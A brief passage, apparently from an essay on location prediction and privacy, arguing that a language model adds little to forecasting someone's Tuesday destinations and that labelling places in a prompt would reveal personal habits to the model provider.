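The language model also adds very little to the Tuesday forecast. Home came first on all four Tuesdays, so a phone could make the forecast by counting. The prompt would have to identify P2 as a swimming pool for the model to account for a public holiday or an early closing time. Adding the two categories would reveal to the provider that someone swims on Tuesdays, but the prompt would still leave out the clinic, the church and the school.
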